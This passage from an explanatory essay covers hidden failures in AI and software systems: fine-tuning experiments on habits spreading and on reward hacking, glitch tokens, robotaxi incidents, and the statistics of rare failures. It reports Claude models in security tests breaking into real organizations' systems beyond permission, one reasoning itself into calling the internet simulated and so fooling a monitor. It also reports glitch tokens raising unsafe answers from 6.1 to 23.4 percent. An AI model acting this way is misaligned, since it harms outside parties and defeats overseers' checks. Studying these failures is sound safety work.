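Employees noticed this immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* shows a text-character drawing that looks more like a goblin than the unicorn OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had asked the model to draw. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes an instruction OpenAI added to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction suppressed the habit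 but did not remove it from the weights. OpenAI also published a command for starting Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the model to keep mentioning goblins.

When OpenAI withdrew Nerdy, it removed a trigger but left the learned association in the model, as xAI did when it deleted Grok's old instructions. OpenAI had no equivalent of Knight's leftover function to delete. The association had also reached the data for the next model, a problem Knight's engineers did not face.

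OpenAI could search its training data for "goblin" somewhat as a programmer searches source code. This worked because the word is distinctive and people already knew to look for it. A search for German in Clarke's lists of numbers would have found nothing.

### Why some habits stay in their context

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used goblins to study when a habit spreads. They fine-tuned two small models to mention goblins, to flatter users, to reason briefly or to reward-hack, each under 15 different system prompts, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. For each one they measured how narrowly the behavior stayed with its training prompt $s$:

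$$\Delta(s) = B(s) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s' \in S} B(s'),$$

where $B$ is the rate of the behavior under a given prompt and $S$ is the set of other prompts, leaving out any that explicitly ask for the behavior. A behavior that occurs equally often everywhere has a $\Delta$ of zero.

They suggest that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without special instructions, influences its behavior under all other prompts. Training under "You are a helpful assistant" changes this default, so the behavior spreads, while training under a very different character mostly changes that character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity under each prompt was from its activity under the default. This distance clearly correlated with $\Delta$ (0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B), but not strongly enough to predict it precisely.

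On this theory, a habit of mentioning goblins learned under a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy might be expected to stay confined to that prompt. In Zhao's experiments with a "playful mentor" prompt, it mostly did, with a $\Delta$ of 61.9 percentage points. But if a model had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, the habit it then learned under other prompts spread almost completely, and the average $\Delta$ fell from 63.5 to 4.8. Reusing answers full of goblins could have had a similar effect at OpenAI, though nobody seems to have tested this.

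Zhao and colleagues also found that they could keep a behavior in its context by penalizing changes in the model's answers under the default prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The penalty reduced mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 percent, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0 to 61.0 percent. Such a penalty would be useful for a personality like Nerdy. But the goblins attracted attention partly because they spread beyond their original context. If a developer had not noticed a harmful behavior, the penalty could make matters worse, because the behavior would be just as strong in its own context and much harder to find elsewhere.

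The penalty worked better when the model learned by reinforcement than when it learned from examples. Standard reinforcement learning on coding problems led to reward hacking in 49.8 percent of answers under the training prompt. With the penalty, the rate was 0.2 percent, and the model kept most of its improvement at coding. Zhao and colleagues think the penalty discouraged the model from trying the hack, so there was little hacking for the reward to reinforce.

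### Laboratory fine-tunes and full-scale models

The exact rates in these experiments are poor estimates of the rates to expect in a commercial model. Most of the experiments add a small, narrow dataset to a finished model. A company training a commercial model uses far more data from many sources, and bad examples are usually a tiny part of it. Dubiński and colleagues call their setup a toy. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with models of 4 and 8 billion weights, and did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models.

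There is better evidence for the general mechanism. The failures that Murray and colleagues found and OpenAI's goblins came from ordinary commercial training that was not designed to produce them. The laboratory results also remain relevant despite dilution, since it is one of the conditions under which Dubiński and colleagues found hidden triggers. But a wrong answer about a sum and excessive mentions of goblins are very different from broad misalignment.

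An experiment at Anthropic by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) comes closer. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, models in a realistic reinforcement-learning setup learned to reward-hack and became misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-like prompts then eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests where the models worked as agents.

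MacDiarmid and colleagues also reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and that Anthropic had begun using it to train Claude. It may have worked better than in the smaller experiments because their models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested each feature in fine-tuning. Learning from its own answers reduced GPT-4.1's misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 21.6 to 11.6 percent. In a separate experiment, training on written reasoning reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. The 75 to 90 percent reduction, however, was measured without the inoculation prompt, the same condition in which most of the inoculated Hitler models had appeared almost free of misalignment.

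## Rare inputs and unfamiliar surroundings

OpenAI's goblins came from a reward, and the models that poisoned fish recipes had learned to do so from examples. Other latent behavior comes from what training left out. Sooner or later, a system in wide use receives an input, or runs in a setting, that its training hardly covered. It often responds as it would in a more familiar situation, and the response can do harm if the actual situation is different. (Ariane 5 is the software parallel, since its alignment function suited another rocket's flight path.)

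### Tokens that training hardly touched

Developers build a model's vocabulary before training it, often from different text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with the smallest units of text and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbors into a new token. A string that is common in the text used to build the vocabulary gets its own token, even if it is only a variable name from one large code repository. If the string then hardly appears in the training data, the model has few examples from which to learn a useful embedding for the token, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Researchers call a token a glitch token if it makes the model's output inconsistent with its input.

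*From Where Words Come* (2026) looked for under-trained tokens in three coding models. In StarCoder2, 44 percent of these tokens came from variable names and their parts. The other two models have larger vocabularies, and most of their under-trained tokens were non-Latin words or characters.

Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B contains "rastructure", an intermediate step in forming "Infrastructure". The software normally keeps merging until it reaches the full word, so the model presumably rarely receives the fragment by itself.

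Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described glitch tokens in a 2023 blog post named after one of them, *SolidGoldMagikarp*. Researchers still cite the post, for instance in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026). *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) analyzed 7,895 glitch tokens from ten models.

A model can inherit a fault along with its vocabulary. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) traces some of the Chinese tokens in the vocabulary shared by OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 to polluted training data. When users asked GPT-4o to repeat one of these tokens, it wrote something irrelevant. On tests of explaining and repeating, the models scored about 50 percent lower with these tokens than with ordinary Chinese ones. GPT-4-turbo, an older model whose vocabulary lacks these tokens, repeated the same strings perfectly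 and could explain almost all of them. The newer models were not worse at Chinese in general.

### Testing every entry in a vocabulary

A model's vocabulary is finite, so developers can test every token in it, though they can't test every possible prompt. Tang and colleagues tested ten models this way, including several from 2026. They asked each model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and labeled the token a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks. Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest failure rate of the ten, failing on 29,451 of its 248,320 tokens, or 11.86 percent. The average was 14.88 percent.

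This definition is broad because it includes tokens that failed only the counting task, which made up between 15 and 29 percent of the total. Spelling and counting are hard for any model that receives tokens instead of letters. A second test is a better sign of practical trouble. Five models had to answer questions about a name, copy text exactly and complete an identifier in code. Each test used 2,000 glitch tokens per model, and the models failed at least one task on 70.7 percent of them.

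Some of those strings may be difficult however they are tokenized. To check, Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell out the same text. Average accuracy rose from 45.2 to 67.8 percent, so a good part of the errors came from the tokens themselves. In one example, a model that received "fortawesome" as a single token described a game about building forts. When the word was split by a space, the model correctly described a library of icons.

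Glitch tokens can also weaken safety training. When Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 percent, compared with 6.1 percent after the replacement. The models' safety training had presumably consisted almost entirely of requests written in ordinary tokens.

Other searches save time by reading the weights before anyone prompts the model. *MUTANT* (2025) added a few dummy tokens to a vocabulary that never occurred in the training data. It then averaged their embeddings and looked for real tokens with similar ones. In symbols, with $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$ and $d_1, \dots, d_m$ for the dummy tokens, the similarity is

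$$s(t) = \frac{e_t \cdot r}{\lVert e_t \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e_{d_i}.$$

A value close to 1 means the token looks as if the model had never seen it. Researchers who study a finished model can't add dummy tokens, but many vocabularies include reserved entries that the developers never used, which can serve the same purpose.

Li et al.'s GlitchHunter looks for clusters of tokens whose embeddings lie close together. GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's next-word prediction very uncertain, as summarized in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025).

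A search of the weights finds only candidates, tokens that the model might handle badly. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gave every token a score based on the weights and listed those more than two standard deviations below the average. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, this gave 9,819 candidates, or 4.88 percent of the vocabulary. The lowest-scoring were reserved entries that stand for no text, so no user could type them. The list for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B had about 6,000 entries and included the Thai words for "that", "have" and "all". Inputs that are rare in the training data can be very common among some users, and if the model does handle these words badly, almost any message in Thai would set off the fault.

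Deleting the merging rules that the software uses to build glitch tokens raised the glitch rate in Qwen3.8-27B, because it fixed about 12,000 tokens but broke about 14,000 normal ones. Without the rule for "rastructure", for example, the software could no longer build "Infrastructure", and the model failed on the three pieces it received instead. Tang and colleagues therefore kept the rules and replaced each glitch token just before it reached the model, choosing the replacement by testing several. This fixed 85.1 percent of glitch tokens on average and broke no normal ones. Developers have to rebuild the list of replacements whenever they change the weights or the vocabulary.

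The evidence about the largest commercial models is much thinner, partly because outsiders cannot read their weights. Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but their source for GPT-6 is a user's bug report about endless repetition. Their source for Opus 5 is *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a post by a user called Hruss. The trigger there is a short phrase of ordinary words that announces text "below" when none follows. Opus 5 then wrote strange passages and, when asked, insisted that they had come from the user. Hruss suspects that the model was filling in the missing part of the prompt, as a model does before any fine-tuning. If so, it was responding to an unfamiliar kind of prompt, and the post gives no evidence that an under-trained token was involved.

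### The Cruise collision, October 2, 2023

A rare input for a driving system is usually a situation on the road. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane.

The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the technical cause, found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Carrier Management (2024) reports that the car could not have predicted the accident and slowed only slightly before it hit her. After she fell, most of her body was out of view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The left wheel ran over her before the car stopped.

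The car could have avoided dragging the pedestrian. According to Cruise's recall report, published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the software was designed to pull the car over out of traffic after a collision in many cases, and to keep it where it was in others. The response depended on who else was involved, how severe the impact seemed and whether it had come from the front or the side. The software classified this impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over with the pedestrian underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

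Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause a second accident. The software chose an action $a(\hat{s})$ that suited its estimate $\hat{s}$ of the situation, but the harm

$$H\bigl(a(\hat{s}),\, s\bigr)$$

also depends on the actual situation $s$. If the estimate is right in every test, the tests measure only $H(a(s), s)$, which can be low even when the same action would be terrible after a mistake.

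Engineers could make such mistakes rarer with better sensors or classification. They could also choose actions that do little harm if the estimate is wrong. Staying put after a real side collision would have caused some inconvenience, whereas moving in a case like this one could kill someone. The car had been tracking a pedestrian directly ahead moments before, and losing track of her was a good reason to stay still.

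Cruise recalled the software on November 7. According to NHTSA, the affected versions were in 950 vehicles, and Cruise mentioned a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path when describing the fault. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits. According to Cruise, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the company had failed to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the collision, that the car had moved forward and dragged the pedestrian.

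### Waymo's stalled cars, December 20, 2025

Cruise's failure involved one car misjudging a collision, while its competitor Waymo had trouble because many of its cars responded cautiously at the same time. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the city's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

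Waymo's software did have a rule to treat an intersection as a four-way stop when its traffic light has lost power. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Waymo said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars occasionally send a request for remote confirmation before continuing. The blackout caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the answers came late.

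If the cars send $\lambda$ requests a minute and Waymo can answer $\mu$, the backlog stays small as long as $\lambda$ is below $\mu$. Once $\lambda$ is higher, the backlog after $t$ minutes is roughly

$$B(t) = (\lambda - \mu)\,t.$$

On a normal day, only a few cars come across a broken traffic light, and requesting confirmation is a precaution that causes little trouble. During the blackout, a large part of the fleet needed confirmation at the same time, and the waiting cars blocked the road. One car tested at one dark signal would have passed, because the fault appears only when many cars request confirmation together. Google's Service Control had a similar weakness when too many copies of it restarted at once.

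According to a news story republished by LexisNexis (2025), Waymo said it had set up the confirmation process during its early deployment and was now adapting it to its current scale. The fleet had grown to more than 2,500 vehicles across several cities. The precaution had suited a small fleet but became a hazard as the fleet grew, even though the cars' behavior at a dark signal may not have changed.

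This failure was easier to foresee than the Cruise collision, because power cuts happen in every city and Waymo could have estimated the number of requests without putting a car on the road. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

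Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo told its cars to park during the blackout and later updated the whole fleet to cross dark intersections "more decisively". The update should reduce requests in the next power cut, but a different event that makes many cars uncertain could still overwhelm the process unless Waymo also increases its capacity to answer.

### Agents that were told they had no internet access

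In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its safety tests had caused harm outside the test environment. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a computer on a made-up network and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. The model had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises, although according to its prompt it had no access and everything was a simulation.

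Trying every machine within reach is a good way to find a flag on a sealed network, but on the open internet it means attacking strangers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, a version of Claude had gained access to the systems of real organizations. The prompt had set no limits on where to look for the flag.

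The six runs formed three incidents, each with a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, because the fictional target had almost the same name. It noticed each time that the system was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems. It wrote early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then talked itself back into the view that the internet was simulated. One of its arguments was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct.
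- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, looked for others and broke into one organization's systems. It stopped when it recognized that the organization was real.

Anthropic at first concluded that these were mainly operational failures and that the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It was also cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

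### Whether the false assumption explains the harm

If a false assumption was the only cause, correcting it should have changed what the models did. Anthropic tested this by editing the records of the runs and letting the models continue from various points. It published the results in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and withdrew part of its first explanation.

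Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence out of context. When fresh copies of the model were shown the computer outputs from the run one at a time, they judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1 percent of its actions. Stronger evidence, introduced just before the model committed to publishing the code, raised the share of continuations that mentioned a possibly real target from about 11 to 88 percent. But the model still went ahead with publishing roughly 45 percent of the time, about as often as before. Only a blunt statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and in 22 percent of those cases it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

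Opus 4.7 made a different false assumption. It usually identified the company as real but treated access as permitted. Adding a record showing that the company was years old made almost no difference, and the model still acted against the target in about two-thirds of continuations. A notice that access was not permitted reduced that share to about 23 percent, with most of the remaining cases being harmless browsing, and a direct prohibition reduced it to zero.

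The research model's decision to stop was weak evidence of better judgment. When Anthropic reran the end of that incident many times, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of cases. It stopped much more reliably in another experiment, where the instructions let it end the task without a penalty if the exercise was broken. There, it always ended the task within four turns of finding its target gone.

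Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the faulty setup. That seems right for Mythos 5, since better evidence changed its writing much more than its actions. For Opus 4.7, a wrong belief about permission explains more of the behavior, although the model hardly ever checked that belief.

Training may have contributed in two ways. Many of Anthropic's training exercises are simulations, so a model that is unsure whether its setting is real may lean toward thinking it is simulated. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts this way, and it was right that the websites were not real. Anthropic had also left out of the final training some exercises that rewarded a model for giving up on an impossible task, which it now considers a mistake. The unfamiliar setting made the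 response harmful, but training had already taught some of it.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports this reading. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, and that in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The behavior evidently does not require a false statement about internet access. But AISI does not know to what extent the agents thought they were in a fictional scenario, and errors in some of its prompts had made the task look impossible.

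### How the runs came to light

No one running Anthropic's tests noticed the intrusions at the time, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed them either. The first of the six runs took place in April, but Anthropic did not begin its review until July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic found all three incidents by the next day, so the evidence was easy to find. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that before the review, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally checked only a sample of the records afterward.

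In August, while collecting records for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found a set of runs that its large review had missed. One of them, from January, contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and then tried to abandon the task, but the command for giving up did not work. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude examined those more closely. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

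AISI noticed its agents' activity much faster. The activity began on July 25, and on July 28 AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The alarm did not depend on what the agents had written about their situation.

This independence is valuable because a monitor can repeat a model's false assumption. Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 run, and the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions. The model had written repeatedly that the internet was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the model's reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. NATS's backup failed for a comparable reason when it repeated the main system's mistake on the same flight plan.

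Anthropic's tests before release had also missed the problem, because they had never combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built such a test on a simulated internet, where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. The newer models caused harm only when they had written, correctly, that the environment was simulated. It is hard to infer from this how they would act on the real internet, where nobody can safely run the test.

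Anthropic now asks its partners to check before every test that the network is sealed and that the task can be solved. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if the setup is wrong. The edited records suggest that the new wording will help, though probably not for long in a run with hundreds of actions. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when the last message before a harmful action reminded it to stay within the exercise, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

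## How much testing it takes to see a rare failure

A reviewer who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 security-test records, chosen at random, would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding any of the six runs in which Claude got into real systems.

The same arithmetic applies to any test of a rare failure. Suppose each input causes the failure with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ tests pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

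$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a failure occurs once in a million inputs, 10,000 tests have a 1 percent chance of revealing it. A million tests have a 63 percent chance, and three million have a 95 percent chance.

More often, testers have seen no failures and want to know how large $p$ could still be. They can look for the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

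If $n$ tests produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability $p$ is about $3/n$. NATS's program had handled 15 million flight plans before the one that stopped it, so the bound was 3 in 15 million, or 2 in 10 million. At about 3 million plans a year, a failure rate at that bound would mean 0.6 failures a year, or one every 20 months.

For a chatbot that answers a billion requests a day, a million tests without a failure put the upper bound at 3,000 failures a day. Lowering that bound to one failure a day takes three billion clean tests, or three days of traffic. Lowering it to one a year takes about 1.1 trillion, or three years of traffic.

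These figures assume that the tests resemble real use, that $p$ stays the same and that testers recognize every failure. If they recognize only a share $s$ of failures, the bound rises to $3/(sn)$. Developers often use a second model to judge a language model's answers, and the second model can miss some bad ones.

### Faults that appear once in thousands of years

Most large programs contain many faults, and some cause failures far more often than others. In a 1984 analysis of service data on IBM's software, Edward Adams of IBM found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running (cited in Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). IBM could see such rare faults because many customers ran the same programs, and 5,000 machines accumulate 5,000 years of running in one year. The fault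 at NATS took about five years to appear, which is frequent by comparison.

One such fault hardly matters to a single customer. But a program with 1,000 of them would fail every five years on average, and removing one would lower the failure rate by only a thousandth. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from removing, early in a program's life, the few defects that caused frequent failures. He thought the typical customer should leave the other defects alone until they caused trouble, partly because repairs can introduce new errors.

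Testing becomes less productive as it goes on, because frequent faults appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as they found it. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time increased almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold.

### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

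A common requirement for passenger aircraft is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. This is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that barely met the requirement would still have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard, a $10^{-9}$ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. One copy of a program that just met this standard would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years, and a single failure would still be a poor basis for an estimate.

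One shortcut is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program, whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough for a flight-control system that receives ten inputs a second, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

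Another shortcut is to have two teams write separate programs for the same task. If each program fails on one input in 100,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together on only one in 10 billion, and testers have to check only the much easier figure. But some inputs are hard for everybody. If $\theta(x)$ is the chance that a team's program fails on input $x$, the chance that both fail on a random input is

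$$\mathbb{E}[\theta(x)^2] = \mathbb{E}[\theta(x)]^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\theta(x)].$$

The last term is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments, separate versions improved reliability, but by much less than they would have if they failed independently.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. By contrast, a chatbot with a billion requests a day receives more than 11,000 inputs a second.

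Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a program has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. If the observer knew nothing about the program beforehand, the probability that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives a probability of one half. After five years without a failure, NATS's program had an even chance of failing in the next five. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, a program must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

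An observer with good reason to trust the program can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from that earlier belief. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that developers can usually justify a strong enough belief. Suppose a company's method has produced ten sufficiently reliable programs in ten attempts. Starting from ignorance, the estimated chance that the eleventh will be as good is 11/12, which is far short of near-certainty. Software engineers also can't build in a safety margin as bridge builders do. A bridge that holds 40 tons will hold 20, but a program that handles one flight plan correctly may fail on another that is almost identical.

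The argument covers only what people can learn from running a program and seeing whether it fails, not what they can learn from reading its code. A programmer who noticed that CrowdStrike's interpreter could read past the end of a list would have learned more than from a billion runs without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini thought mathematical proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though in 1993 they knew of no such case. The argument also does not rule out testing for more modest targets. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

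### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Testers can learn more by repeating an input to a language model than to most programs, because the software running the model picks tokens at random. The same prompt can produce a refusal a thousand times and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose the most probable token, it answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

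Each prompt therefore has an elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment. They convert each probability $p$ into a score $\psi$ and rely on a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is close to a straight line at the high end:

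$$\psi = -\log(-\log p), \qquad \log \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of $n$ prompts should be near the score that a share $1/n$ of prompts exceed, which gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

Since $a$ is negative, under the formula $p_n$ rises with $n$, and $-\log p_n$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. If $-\log p_n$ is 10 for the worst of 100 prompts and 7 for the worst of 1,000, it should be 4.9 for the worst of 10,000 and about 3.4 for the worst of 100,000. The worst prompt's elicitation probability would rise from about 1 in 22,000 with 100 prompts to about 1 in 30 with 100,000.

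Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

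In most of these experiments, the behavior was writing one specific harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate the probability of that sentence without sampling. But a real user could get the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword, and the forecasts were still fairly accurate.

The worst prompt is also not the only danger. With one answer to each of $n$ prompts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

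$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which can be high even if every $p_i$ is small. The detection formula is the special case in which all the $p_i$ are equal.

The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in deployment would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the line would continue that far, but checking would be too expensive.

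### Estimating what is too rare to sample

Sometimes a test produces no examples of the behavior. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem with three very small models that always output the most probable token, so all the randomness came from the input. They drew inputs from a specified distribution, such as random English words, and estimated how often the model would produce a particular token. They measured the true probabilities, which were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, by brute force with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

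Their more successful approach was importance sampling. It draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ that makes the rare token more likely, then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

If an input is 1,000 times as common under $q$ as under $D$, each success with it counts as only a thousandth of a success. Importance sampling still has to find inputs that produce the token, so Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity, which doesn't require finding any. They recorded this activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. With $n$ records, this gives $n^2$ artificial ones, enough to include very rare combinations. This method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

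*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods again on the same models. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the known answers, which a developer would not have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate, because it treats the two parts as independent when they are not.

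Parulekar and Liu propose splitting the rare event into a series of more common ones. They score each internal state $u$ by how close the target token is to being the model's choice, and set a series of rising thresholds $L_1, \dots, L_K$. Then

$$\Pr(s(u) \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\bigl(s(u) \ge L_k \mid s(u) \ge L_{k-1}\bigr),$$

where $L_0$ is low enough for every state to pass. Thirty steps that each have a probability of one half give about $10^{-9}$. At every step, the method discards the states below the threshold, copies the others and varies the copies slightly. Its estimates were less biased than those of the recombination method but more scattered. A developer who mainly fears underestimating a danger might still prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

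Angell and colleagues worked with larger models and whole answers. They kept the prompt fixed and used importance sampling, drawing answers from a version of the model whose internal activity they had shifted toward harmful behavior. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

They also found that harmless rewording could change the probability enormously. For Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but 19 percent for a paraphrase. An accurate estimate for one prompt may therefore reveal little about the probability for another.

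Other recent methods also sample whole answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a random search through possible texts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) tracks answers as the model writes them and devotes more samples to those that seem to be heading toward the rare event.

### Tests drawn from real use

All these estimates depend on which inputs the testers choose. If $D(x)$ is the share of input $x$ in a test and $g(x)$ is its activation rate, the overall failure rate in the test is

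$$p = \sum_x D(x)\,g(x).$$

Real use has its own shares, $D'(x)$, and can have a very different failure rate even though the model and $g$ are the same.

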